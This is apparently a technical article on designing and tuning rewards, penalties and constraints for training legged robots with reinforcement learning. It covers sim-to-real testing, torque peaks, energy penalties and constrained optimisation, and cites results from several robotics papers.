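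A Fourier transform reveals vibration by splitting a signal into its frequencies. *Mind the Phase* (2026) applies it to the joint angles, after subtracting each joint's average, and uses the same jitter measure in simulation and on hardware. Five seconds of data at 50 samples per second can separate frequencies 0.2 cycles per second apart, up to 25 cycles per second. Only a small share of fast movement is acceptable. For example, if a joint swings by 0.3 radian at 2 cycles per second and vibrates by 0.03 radian at 15, the vibration has 1 per cent of the swing's power but 5.6 times its peak acceleration. Results also vary between training runs. In one simulated comparison in *Mind the Phase*, leaving out a single policy reduced the ratio between two groups' average jitter from 2.23 to 1.43. The differences on hardware were not statistically significant.

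A push test needs pushes of known strength and many repetitions. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked the Go1 three times, harder each time, and estimated the strength of the kicks from the speed the body gained. The robot stumbled but never fell. Wu and colleagues pulled their Go2 sideways 20 times with a force of 80 to 100 newtons. Even if a robot does not fall in 20 pushes, its true fall rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

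### Averages and peaks

Suppose a knee gearbox tolerates momentary peaks of 50 newton-metres. In gait A, the knee exerts a steady 8 newton-metres. In gait B, it exerts 7.9, but once a minute the foot lands badly and the torque reaches 60 for one control step. At 50 control steps per second, that is one step in 3,000. The average squared torques are

A: 8² = 64

B: (2,999 × 7.9² + 60²) / 3,000 = 63.6

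A torque penalty slightly favours gait B, which overloads the gearbox ten times in ten minutes.

At a torque weight of −0.0002, each peak reduces the reward by 0.72. If the gait that causes the peak also raises the speed-tracking reward by 0.001 per control step, it adds 3 per minute, about four times the penalty for the peak. A penalty term therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will avoid the penalized event.

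Increasing the penalty weight makes torque peaks rarer, but very rare peaks have little effect on training. A peak that occurs once every ten hours would occur about 80 times in the 34 simulated days (147 million control steps) that Rudin and colleagues used for training. It could still break the gearbox of a robot that works every day, so ruling it out requires an enforced limit.

The test log should keep the largest value for each joint and foot as well as the average, using values measured at every physics step. If the torque is 60 newton-metres in one of the ten physics steps within a control step and 6 in the others, the average is only 11.4. Long tests are easy to run in simulation because 4,096 robots that each walk for ten minutes provide 683 hours of data.

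Averaging over repeated movements also hides peaks. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) averages a quadruped's pitch rate over about 40 cycles of a rocking motion before comparing the robot with its simulation. This suits a test of the simulator because it removes random variation, but in a test for damage it would reduce an excess force of 300 newtons in a single cycle to about 7.5 newtons.

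### From the simulator to the full range

Engineers start with tests in which a fall does no damage. After any retraining, they repeat the tests from the start, since the new policy may have new faults.

**Unseen terrain and friction.** The first tests are run in simulation and include conditions outside the training range. Wu and colleagues trained with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5 and tested from 0.2 to 1.0. Their test suite, RoboGauge, finds the hardest level of each terrain that the robot crosses in more than 80 per cent of attempts. It combines the measures at that level using a weighted geometric mean, so one bad result lowers the score sharply. With equal weights, seven results of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.68, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary average.

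If the robot falls only outside the training range, the engineer widens the randomisation. If it crosses the terrain but slips, scrapes its shins or lands too hard, the engineer needs to change a penalty weight. Wider randomisation does not always improve tracking. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall, had a forward speed error of 0.35 m/s after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

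The engineer then runs the unchanged policy in a second simulator that computes contact differently, often MuJoCo for a policy trained in Isaac Gym. A policy that vibrates or falls only in the second simulator probably relies on the first one's physics. The remedy is a better motor or contact model, or randomisation of the uncertain part, rather than a new penalty weight.

This stage can include the robot's own software. Menlo's *Understanding Your Simulation Environment* describes feeding simulated motion-sensor signals from MuJoCo to the real firmware, which catches policies that depend on a simplified software path the robot doesn't have. Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026) attributes failures on real robots more to late messages, missed deadlines and sensor drift than to small friction errors. Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment*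 describes adding random delays to the motor responses before any hardware test. If the policy fails only with these delays, the engineer fixes the software or includes such delays in the randomisation.

**Tests on a crane.** The robot first hangs from a crane with its feet in the air, so that ground contact can't affect the result. If the joints lag, overshoot or shake more than in simulation, the motor model is wrong. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) uses this test on ANYmal, comparing target and measured joint movements. The robot then walks with the rope slack, because a tight rope would carry weight and steady the body. An ANYmal policy trained without a motor model failed the walking test and the crane caught the robot, while policies trained with a learned or fitted motor model walked.

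**Low speed on flat ground.** With the robot off the crane, the engineer tests slow commands in every direction and checks noise, slip and motor temperature. In *SHOES* (2026), which adapts walking policies to different footwear, the original policy moved the barefoot robot backwards at 0.15 m/s when commanded to go 0.30 m/s, which a test of forward walking alone would have missed. If the simulated robot is equally slow, the penalties may be too high. If only the real robot is slow, as the researchers concluded here, the motor model or the randomisation needs improvement.

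The control rate can be changed without retraining. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained their policy at 50 control steps per second and found that the Go1 looked more agile and stable when they ran it at 100. They judged this by eye, so the torque and vibration measurements would still need repeating at the new rate.

Tests of fast running, stairs, loads and pushes come last. In *Towards bridging the gap*, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but peaked near 3 m/s on hardware, because the battery current reached its limit of 32 amperes. Fixing this requires adding a battery limit to the simulator's motor model, since no penalty weight would do it.

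Stair tests can reveal a missing or weak penalty even when the robot succeeds. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested each policy on ANYmal-D with 50 ascents and descents of a staircase. The average speeds were nearly the same, so the researchers used contacts between the lower legs and the stairs as their main measure. If such contacts also occur in simulation, the engineer can raise the weight of the collision penalty. If they don't, the terrain or the randomisation is probably too easy.

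### How well simulation predicts the robot

Wu and colleagues tested how well simulation predicts performance on a real Go2, using a policy that had done well in training but much worse on the robot. They scored six quantities from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, on flat ground and 10 cm stairs. They then compared the real scores with those from Isaac Gym, the training simulator, and RoboGauge, which runs in MuJoCo. The table gives the average difference between the simulated and real scores.

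| Measure | Isaac Gym | RoboGauge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear speed tracking | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Turning-rate tracking | 0.155 | 0.024 |
| Motor power | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| Joint limits | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Sideways tilt | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Torque smoothness | 0.058 | 0.018 |

RoboGauge's predictions were two to six times closer to the robot's results than Isaac Gym's on five measures, but Isaac Gym's were four times closer on linear speed. The paper's main comparison averages the two tracking measures, so it doesn't show this exception. Isaac Gym was most misleading on the stairs, where the robot achieved a turning score of 0.27. Isaac Gym had predicted 0.57 and RoboGauge 0.25.

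This shows that a second simulator can expose faults the first one misses, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose a policy they already knew had failed to transfer. A broader check is to compare RoboGauge's overall scores for four policies with their results on the robot. CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ are earlier training methods.

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Sideways pulls survived, of 20 | Result on tiled stairs, of 85 |
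|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own | 0.67 | 18 | 85 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 | 18 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 | 24 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 | 12 |

The scores ranked all four policies correctly for the pulls and identified the best one on the stairs. However, each policy had only 20 pulls, so the differences between the three earlier methods could be chance. The stair results seem to count steps, so they are not 85 independent trials. HIM and DreamWaQ also received slower commands in RoboGauge than the other two.

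The scores are less useful for predicting how often a robot will fail. On RoboGauge's forward stair test, CTS scored 0.75 and the best policy scored 0.78. On the real tiles, however, CTS managed only 18 out of 85, while the best policy managed all 85. The tiles had a friction coefficient of 0.38, whereas the simulated score is an average over coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. An engineer who expects smooth tiles should check the result for that friction separately.

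Cha and colleagues compared three ways of preparing TOCABI for simulator errors. The first was ordinary domain randomisation, and the second applied random forces to the joints. The third, their own, uses a small neural network that turns the robot's current state into disturbing torques of up to 50 newton-metres and gets new random parameters in every episode. Because these torques depend on the robot's movement, they can imitate effects such as a springy joint or soft ground.

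All three methods produced policies that walked on the laboratory floor with similar speed errors. The harder tests separated them.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider parameter ranges, Isaac Gym: success rate | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Springs added to joints, MuJoCo: speed at a command of 0.8 m/s | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
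| Soft, rough ground and altered feet, MuJoCo: policies still walking after 60 s | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Real robot on a gym mat | All policies fell | Some succeeded | All succeeded |

For the last test, the researchers also fitted heavier feet and extra batteries. The soft-ground simulation correctly predicted how the three methods would rank on the mat. The test with wider ranges used 2,048 simulated robots per method, but it wrongly ranked domain randomisation above random forces.

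The likely reason is that the test mostly varied the same properties that domain randomisation had varied in training, and added sensor noise and pushes that only the policies trained with randomisation had encountered. It therefore measured how well those policies handled familiar errors. A soft mat changes the contact itself, which none of the ranges covered. A few simulated tests can be more informative than thousands of others if they include the kind of error the robot will meet.

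The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per method. For the policy trained with domain randomisation, the paper also reports a forward speed error of 0.20 m/s under normal MuJoCo conditions at a command of 0.8 m/s, but an average speed of 0.42 m/s in what seems to be the same situation. That average implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, so ordinary tests may already have shown that this policy was weaker.

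### A restriction that was too tight

Some failures call for a looser restriction. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate ANYmal policy to stand up after a fall, and had to guard against hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. The policy worked on the robot at the first attempt, but its success rate reached 100 per cent only after they relaxed the restrictions on joint speed.

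A robot on its back has to swing its legs to roll over, and the energy of a swing grows with the square of its speed. A leg limited to 4 rad/s therefore has only 44 per cent of the energy it would have at 6 rad/s. The successful movements mostly stayed below 6 rad/s, half the motors' maximum, so the hardware allowed faster movement than slow walking requires.

The robot then stood up from all nine starting poses the researchers tried, including one almost upside down. Nine successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

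If joint speeds stay at the permitted maximum during failed attempts while torque and contact force remain well below their limits, the speed limit may be too tight. The next step is to relax only that limit in simulation, retrain, and measure peak speed, torque and contact force again before returning to the robot.

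## What tuning costs, and how short the list can be

Estimates of how long it takes to tune a walking reward range from two days to several months. Hwangbo and colleagues give the lowest, about two days for someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning well. Their policy for standing up after a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but safety concerns such as hard impacts were difficult to express as costs, so they had to revise the cost function several times. The person who trained this policy had also never worked with a real robot.

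Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that tuning often takes several months. This figure and the one from 2019 are the researchers' own estimates, and neither paper includes a record of hours or training runs. Hwangbo is an author of both. In 2019 he and his colleagues argued that learning was quicker than building a controller by hand, which they said takes months for each manoeuvre. In 2023 he and his new colleagues argued that limits were a quicker alternative to penalties, so a high estimate of tuning time suited their argument.

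The figures also cover different work. Kim and colleagues were referring to policies that walk robustly and look natural, often with ten or more reward terms. Hwangbo and colleagues did not count motor modelling in their two days, and estimate that building a conventional motor model for ANYmal takes at least three weeks.

Kim and colleagues counted between 6 and 14 terms in five earlier papers on legged robots. For humanoids, Seo and colleagues put the usual number at 20 or more. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 14 terms for the quadruped ANYmal-D and 16 for Fourier's humanoid GR-1, which had to cross stepping stones, beams and gaps. Once the robots could walk, a second training stage added penalties on joint movement while standing (two for ANYmal-D and one for GR-1) so that standing would transfer better to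 the real machines. The counts of 14 and 16 seem to leave these penalties out. Training took several days, and the paper lists the resulting slow tuning as a limitation.

### Terms that interact

In a small tuning example in simulation, Kim and colleagues began with a reward for moving forward at 1 m/s or more and a penalty on torque. The robot touched the ground with its body, its feet slipped, and it did not trot as they wanted. They then added a penalty for each fault in turn and adjusted that penalty's weight until the result was acceptable.

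| Run | Change | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Deviation from trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
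| 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In run 2, the stronger contact penalty almost eliminated body contact, but the feet slipped twice as fast as before. In run 6, the slip penalty reduced the speed reward by almost a fifth. The gait term then raised the slip from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s. Correcting that would require raising the slip weight again, which would probably reduce the speed reward further.

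Kim and colleagues designed this example to show the advantage of limits. They don't report repeating the runs with other seeds, so the small rise in slip at the end could be chance. An engineer who first calculated the size of each penalty could also have skipped some of the early runs, whose weights were far too low to matter.

The example needed about three runs per fault. At that rate, a list of ten penalties would need 30 runs, before any repeats. Done one after another, these would take ten hours at the 20 minutes Rudin and colleagues needed for rough terrain, or two weeks at eleven hours each, the length of Hwangbo and colleagues' longest training run. For their main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained one policy for 24 hours with information from the simulator, then trained a second for 8 hours to imitate it from the robot's own sensors. Thirty rounds of that would take 40 days.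 Differences in training time could therefore explain much of the gap between two days and several months.

### Moving the weights to another robot

The same researchers also took a 12-term reward they had carefully tuned for Raibo, a quadruped built at their university, and used it to train a simulated ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They scaled the torque weight to the robot's mass and left the other weights unchanged. ANYmal C followed its commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal angles. The reward included a penalty for that posture, but it was too small on ANYmal C to correct the problem.

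This is direct evidence that weights can fail on a new robot, because the reward was the same on both. But it covers only one pair of robots, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how much retuning ANYmal C would have needed. Even when they replaced most penalties with limits and kept only three reward terms, they changed the torque weight for nearly every robot. It ranged from 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas to 0.03 for Mini Cheetah.

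He and colleagues used the same weights on ANYmal-D and GR-1 for following commands, falls, action rate, and roll and pitch rates. But GR-1's weight on excess torque is one hundredth of ANYmal-D's, and its weight on joint acceleration is 400 times larger for one joint in each arm. They don't report training GR-1 with ANYmal-D's weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether GR-1 needed different ones.

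Kim, Kim and Park (2023), in *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, tried a grid of speed and torque weights on a simulated ANYmal and on a 260 kg quadruped of their own design. ANYmal scored best near the middle of the grid. At the lowest speed weight, 2, the heavy robot stood still at every torque weight.

They explain that a heavy robot needs a lot of torque to walk, so the torque penalty makes standing more attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty is negligible at their smallest torque weight, 10⁻²⁰. The speed term may matter more. As printed, it is exp(−e²/4), where e is the speed error. If the training commands are spread evenly over their range of 0 to 2 m/s, a standing robot earns 75 per cent of the maximum speed reward on average. At a speed weight of 2, walking then adds at most 0.5 per step, which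 other penalties or frequent falls could easily outweigh.

### Another terrain or speed

Wu and colleagues trained one Go2 policy for mixed terrain and another for fast running on flat ground, with different reward settings. The target body height was 0.38 m for mixed terrain and 0.33 m for fast running, where a lower body is more stable. The fast policy also had an extra term for asymmetrical hips:

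(forward command / total speed command) × (|front left + front right| + |rear left + rear right|)

The variables in the second bracket are hip angles. When the left and right hips mirror each other, their angles cancel and the term is zero. The first bracket applies the term at full strength when the robot runs straight ahead, at 71 per cent when it runs diagonally, and not at all when it moves sideways and needs to use its hips unevenly. Wu and colleagues don't report what happens when either policy is trained with the other's settings.

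In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated Go1 using PPO with an energy penalty, and tested the same range of penalty weights on several tasks. On ground with bumps of up to 15 cm, the robot performed poorly without the penalty and much better at a weight of 0.005. When its task was to run as fast as possible, it reached 2.12 m/s without the penalty but only 1.62 m/s at the same weight.

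There is also evidence that one set of weights can cover very different terrain. For both robots in Kim, Kim and Park's grids, the best weights for rough ground overlapped with the best for stairs. He and colleagues used a single list per robot for all their terrains. On every attempt in simulation, both of their robots crossed an obstacle course they had never trained on. The case for separate weights is therefore stronger for different speeds than for different terrains.

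### Another learning algorithm

For *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained a simulated G1 with PPO and with FastTD3, one of the two algorithms behind the later 15-minute training. With a reward that others had tuned for PPO, PPO produced a natural walk, but FastTD3 produced arm movements too abrupt to test on the physical robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but with those penalties PPO learned slowly and produced a walk too slow to be useful.

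The best possible gait under a given reward is the same for every algorithm, but when two gaits earn nearly the same return, how an algorithm explores can decide which one it finds. The researchers judged these gaits by eye and report no smoothness measurements or repeat runs for this comparison, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Sabatini and colleagues matched PPO's scores with a different algorithm on rewards designed for PPO, though equal scores don't guarantee equally good gaits.

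### Faults nobody has seen

Designers add most penalties after noticing a fault, as Wu and colleagues did when the Go2 splayed its thighs. A fault that has not yet appeared goes unpenalized unless an existing term happens to cover it. For example, the reward for the Go2 that overheated had two penalties on motor power but none on the temperature of the robot's hottest motor.

A penalty can also restrict useful movements that its designers did not foresee. To prevent jumping gaits, He and colleagues gave GR-1 a penalty of 5 for every control step with both feet in the air, which cancels the full reward for tracking speed. On a narrow row of stepping stones, the real robot once put its right foot where the left had no room to land. It hopped, switched feet in the air and reached the next stone. The penalty for a fall was 200, so a brief jump was still better than falling. With a much higher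 jumping penalty, the robot might have learned to fall instead.

### Energy as the only penalty

One way to shorten the list is to penalise energy. Vibration, flailing legs and a deep crouch all waste it, so a single term could discourage all of them. Fu and colleagues took this approach in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), with a reward that combined velocity tracking and energy use. Mahankali and colleagues used

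penalty = λ × (mechanical power + motor heat + 42 − 200)

where λ is the weight and the other quantities are in watts. Motor heat depends on squared torque, and 42 is a constant battery load. The researchers fitted these parts to the real robot's battery consumption. The 200 is a survival bonus.

At the slowest command, the vibrating A1 described earlier used about 615 watts more mechanical power than the A1 with penalties. At λ = 0.005, this formula would subtract 3.1 more per step from its reward, about twice the maximum tracking reward of 1.5 in Mahankali and colleagues' flat-ground task. At λ = 0.0001, the lowest nonzero weight they tried, the difference would be only 0.06, about what the A1 gained by vibrating. Even a single penalty can therefore need careful weighting.

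Mahankali and colleagues trained policies to run as fast as possible, with three policies at each of nine weights. The table gives the highest speeds in simulation.

| Energy weight λ | Peak speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 |
| 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| 0.0002 | 1.49 |
| 0.0005 | 1.58 |
| 0.001 | 1.64 |
| 0.002 | 1.58 |
| 0.005 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 1.45 |
| 0.02 | 1.37 |

The lowest positive weight already reduces the speed by more than a quarter, and increasing it fiftyfold makes little further difference. The size of the energy penalty can't explain this. The reward in this task is roughly the speed in metres per second, so running 0.57 m/s faster adds about 0.57 to the reward. At λ = 0.0001, the robot would have to use an extra 5,700 watts to cancel that gain. PPO probably settled on a slower gait early in training and never found the faster one. The researchers judged the unpenalised policies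 unsafe to run on the robot, so those were not a real alternative.

The energy penalty alone also failed when the robot had to learn a wide range of commands. Training started with commands of up to 1 m/s forward and 1 rad/s turning, and both limits could rise to 10 as the robot improved. PPO performed poorly with only the task reward and the energy penalty, but much better with a longer list of hand-designed terms.

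The two-part reward did about as well as the longer list when a method adjusted the balance between task and energy during training. The robot used no more energy and was better at high forward speeds but worse at fast turning. Trained with the same method to run as fast as possible, the robot reached 2.86 m/s in simulation. A real Go1 reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the test ended. The researchers still chose the starting value of λ by hand, using 0.005 for some tasks and 0.0002 for others.

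An energy penalty does little to prevent faults that use hardly any extra energy, such as leaning, dragging a lightly loaded foot or brushing a shin against a step. For the fast policies, Mahankali and colleagues ended the episode when anything except a foot touched the ground.

### Fewer than ten terms

In their December 2025 paper on 15-minute training, Seo and colleagues give a short list of reward terms for humanoids. They add a term only when they find it necessary, and end up with fewer than ten for walking. Two reward the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate, one rewards it for staying up, and another guides the height of the swinging foot. The rest penalise extreme joint angles, feet that cross or point in different directions, a tilted torso and a high action rate.

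The list has no separate penalty on torque, joint acceleration, foot slip or contact force, but some of the terms it does include probably have some of the same effects. The penalty on extreme joint angles discourages a deep crouch, which would need high torque in the knees, and the action-rate penalty discourages vibration.

Seo and colleagues used nearly the same list for the G1 and the T1 with three algorithms: PPO, FastTD3 and the related FastSAC. The robots trained on flat and rough ground, with pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. PPO, the slowest of the three, struggled with the frequent pushes. Policies trained this way also ran on real G1 and T1 robots.

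The learning curves for walking show only the reward for following the commanded speed. A policy could score well on that and still slip or land hard, and the paper reports no hardware measurements of slip, torque or motor temperature. The researchers tested many settings of the learning algorithm but did not remove reward terms one at a time. Their result shows that a list this short can produce a humanoid that walks on real ground, but not which terms are needed or whether the robot strains its hardware more than one trained with a longer list.

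The result also seems to conflict with the same group's earlier finding that PPO and FastTD3 need different penalties. The new recipe may have made the algorithms behave more alike, but the earlier difference was in the gaits, which a plot of speed tracking would not show.

### Design choices outside the reward

The short list works together with other parts of the training program, several of which do the job of a familiar penalty.

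| Fault | Term in a longer list | Counterpart in Seo and colleagues' recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Joints hitting their stops | Joint-limit penalty | Policy outputs restricted to each joint's range |
| Torso or arms touching the ground | Contact penalty | Episode ends at the first such contact |
| Uneven steps | Gait or symmetry term | Mirrored copies of the training data |
| Stepping on the spot when told to stand | Standing penalties | A command of zero in 20 per cent of draws |

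The penalty weights also rise automatically as episodes become longer, and domain randomisation discourages movements that work only under exact conditions. Even the robot's normal standing pose reflects design knowledge, because the policy's outputs are offsets from it.

Mahankali and colleagues relied on similar measures for their two-part reward. They ended episodes on unwanted contact, and also when power exceeded 800 watts in a single step. They needed the power limit because high-speed commands otherwise triggered the real robot's emergency stop. The limit acts as a very large penalty, though it isn't listed among the reward terms.

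Some of these choices are easier than choosing a weight. Seo and colleagues calculate the output range from each joint's limit and its standing angle, so the same rule applies to any robot. But this range can be too restrictive, because a joint near its limit sometimes needs a target beyond that limit to produce enough torque. They recommend removing the restriction if the robot can't produce enough torque. Once they had stabilised the rest of the training, their own policies also learned without it.

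A short reward list is easier to tune because each new penalty has fewer others to interact with. But engineers still have to choose the output limits, the rules for ending episodes early and the randomisation. An engineer who copies the reward terms without these may get a very different gait.

### What faster training changes

At 15 minutes per run, an engineer could repeat the nine-run example from Kim and colleagues in two and a quarter hours, or in under seven hours with three seeds per setting. Seo and colleagues say short training times let them find the stronger penalties for FastTD3 efficiently. They can also retrain quickly when a test on the robot reveals a simulator error.

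Someone still has to watch the gait, decide what is wrong and test the policy on the robot. A fault that appears after an hour of walking takes an hour to find, however fast the training was. Fast training also makes it easier to fit the weights closely to one simulator and one algorithm, so the final policy still needs testing in a second simulator and on hardware.

### Automatic weight search

A program can also choose the weights, as in Kim, Kim and Park's grid search. They divided about 4,100 simulated robots among 28 combinations of speed and torque weights for ANYmal and 16 for the heavy robot, and trained a separate policy for each combination. The program then scored the policies on speed, torque and body tilt, and kept the best. The search produced usable weights for both robots, but they did not test them on hardware or compare them with weights tuned by hand. The grid was also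 coarse. The four torque weights for the heavy robot spanned 18 powers of ten, so if they were evenly spaced, each was a million times larger than the last, and the range of usable weights can be much narrower than that gap.

Trying every combination of weights quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. With three values for each of 14 weights, testing all 4.8 million or so combinations would take 136 years on one machine at 15 minutes each. With eight weights, testing all 6,561 would take 68 days. More selective methods need far fewer runs. Kim, Kim and Park suggest a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the best settings found so far. A language model can go further by writing new reward terms and revising them after each run. All these methods need a separate score to choose between policies, and if that score omits foot slip, the search may select a policy that lets the robot's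 feet slide. Physical measurements from tests of finished policies can provide this score. Wu and colleagues used RoboGauge this way to choose the best of three training runs for each method.

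## Replacing penalties with limits

Weights are hard to choose partly because they have no physical unit. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the engineer state how much of an unwanted quantity is acceptable, and the training program then solves

maximise the expected return, subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ Dₖ for every k

where each cost Cₖ measures one unwanted quantity and Dₖ is its threshold.

Suppose a robot should raise its feet 0.1 m. If the reward for a foot height h is w × h and the effort penalty grows as c × h², the return is highest at h = w / (2c). The engineer doesn't know c, which differs between robots. Doubling the torque weight also raises c and would roughly halve the height. With a constraint, the engineer sets the height directly. Kim and colleagues define the cost as minus the foot's peak height, so the threshold is −0.1 regardless of the other weights.

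### Three rewards and eleven constraints

Kim and colleagues keep three reward terms, which penalise squared errors in speed and turning rate, squared torque, and the first and second differences of the joint targets. Everything else is a constraint. The table gives the thresholds for their quadruped Raibo and the values it reached in simulation.

| Constrained quantity | Threshold | Raibo |
|---|---|---|
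| Share of joints outside their angle range | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Share of joints above their speed limit | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Share of joints above their torque limit | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Probability of contact by a part other than the feet | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Probability of a body height or tilt outside its range | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Share of feet out of step with the prescribed gait | 0.25 | 0.16 |
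| Vertical speed, roll rate and pitch rate, averaged | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Slip speed | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Peak height of a swinging foot | at least 0.07 m | 0.11 m |
| Height of the highest foot | at most 0.11 m | 0.09 m |
| Difference between mirrored movements | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The first six are probabilistic constraints. Their cost is zero while the robot behaves acceptably and positive when it doesn't, so the average cost is a probability or a share. The other five are average constraints, which limit the mean of a measured quantity. Slip is an average constraint because a foot can't always stay still on slippery ground, so the robot couldn't keep the probability of slipping near zero.

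The gait constraint compares each foot's motion with a clock that schedules the foot to be in the air for half of every cycle. A robot that stands still fails to match the clock half the time, which is twice what the threshold allows. The constraint therefore rules out standing still as a solution, which the three reward terms alone would allow.

### The logarithmic barrier

To enforce the thresholds, Kim and colleagues modify a method called interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which adds a logarithm for each constraint to the return J:

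maximise J + Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ) / t

Here Jₖ is the discounted sum of cost k, and dₖ = Dₖ / (1 − γ) is the threshold Dₖ converted to the same scale. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.99, a threshold of 0.025 becomes 2.5. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as Jₖ approaches dₖ.

In effect, the barrier is a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. A small increase in Jₖ lowers the objective by 1 / (t × margin) per unit, where the margin is dₖ − Jₖ. They set t to 100. At Raibo's body-contact probability of 0.002, the margin is 2.3 and the effective weight is 0.004. At a probability of 0.0249, the margin is 0.01 and the weight is 1. (The program also rescales its cost estimates, so these numbers show the pattern and not the exact weights.)

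An untrained policy breaks most of the limits, and the logarithm of a negative margin doesn't exist. Before each update i, the program therefore sets a temporary limit:

dₖⁱ = max(dₖ, Jₖ + α dₖ)

with α = 0.02. If an untrained robot has its body on the ground half the time, its discounted contact cost is 50 and the true limit is 2.5. The temporary limit is 50.05, just above the current cost. When an update lowers the cost to 49, the limit drops to 49.05, and so on down to 2.5, where it stays. On the way down, the margin is always 0.05, so the barrier works like an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight of 0.2. For foot clearance, whose threshold is negative, the printed formula would put the temporary limit below the current cost, so the software presumably uses the threshold's absolute value.

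The barrier has its own settings. At t = 10, Raibo stayed well within its limits (its slip speed was 0.07 m/s, for example) but followed commands less well. At t = 1,000, or with α raised to 0.2, it exceeded some of them. Kim and colleagues still used the same t and α for every robot. The method also requires a prediction of each constraint's future cost. They used one network for all these predictions, with a tenth of the parameters that separate networks would need.

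### What happened on seven robots

Kim and colleagues trained policies in simulation for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They ran two of the policies on real robots, Raibo and Mini Cheetah. Raibo ran at 2 m/s on grass and climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s.

They trained a constrained policy for the heavier ANYmal C using the settings tuned for Raibo, changing only the torque weight, which they reduced in inverse proportion to mass. The policy followed commands about as well as Raibo's, whereas the 12-term reward had failed the same test. They also repeated the small tuning example, which took three runs with constraints instead of the nine it took with penalties.

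| Run | Constraint added | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Deviation from trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body contact, 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Slip, 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Gait, 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The terms still interact. The gait constraint nearly doubled the slip, much as the gait penalty had raised it in the earlier series. But the slip stayed below its threshold, so nobody had to readjust that limit. The final speed reward was 0.92, compared with 0.87 with penalties.

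### How much tuning remains

Kim and colleagues changed only one reward coefficient between robots, the one for torque, but they also changed several thresholds. The minimum foot height is 5 cm for the two smallest robots, 7 cm for the other quadrupeds and 15 cm for Atlas. The slip limit rises from 0.2 to 0.5 m/s for Atlas, whose feet are boxes instead of spheres. They set Atlas's hip range by watching videos of the robot walking, so that it wouldn't spread its legs too far.

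Most of these limits are easier to choose than a penalty weight because a designer can base them on measurements of the leg. The software reads the joint speed and torque limits from the file that describes the robot. However, the thresholds for slip and unwanted body motion came from logs of earlier training runs, so choosing them still involved trial and error, although physical units make a threshold easier to interpret than a weight.

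The prescribed gait encodes the most design knowledge, because someone has to choose the stepping frequency and the order of the feet. But the constraint also makes it easy to request a new behaviour. The researchers got Mini Cheetah to bound instead of trot by changing the order of the feet, and to crawl under an obstacle by changing the permitted body height and hip range.

The three weights did not stay fixed on Raibo either. Its velocity error was 0.50 with the constrained method and 0.36 with the tuned reward. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher error to their quadratic tracking term. Switching to the usual exponential form reduced the error to 0.37, but they had to raise the tracking weight from 10 to 200 and the torque weight from 0.005 to 0.03.

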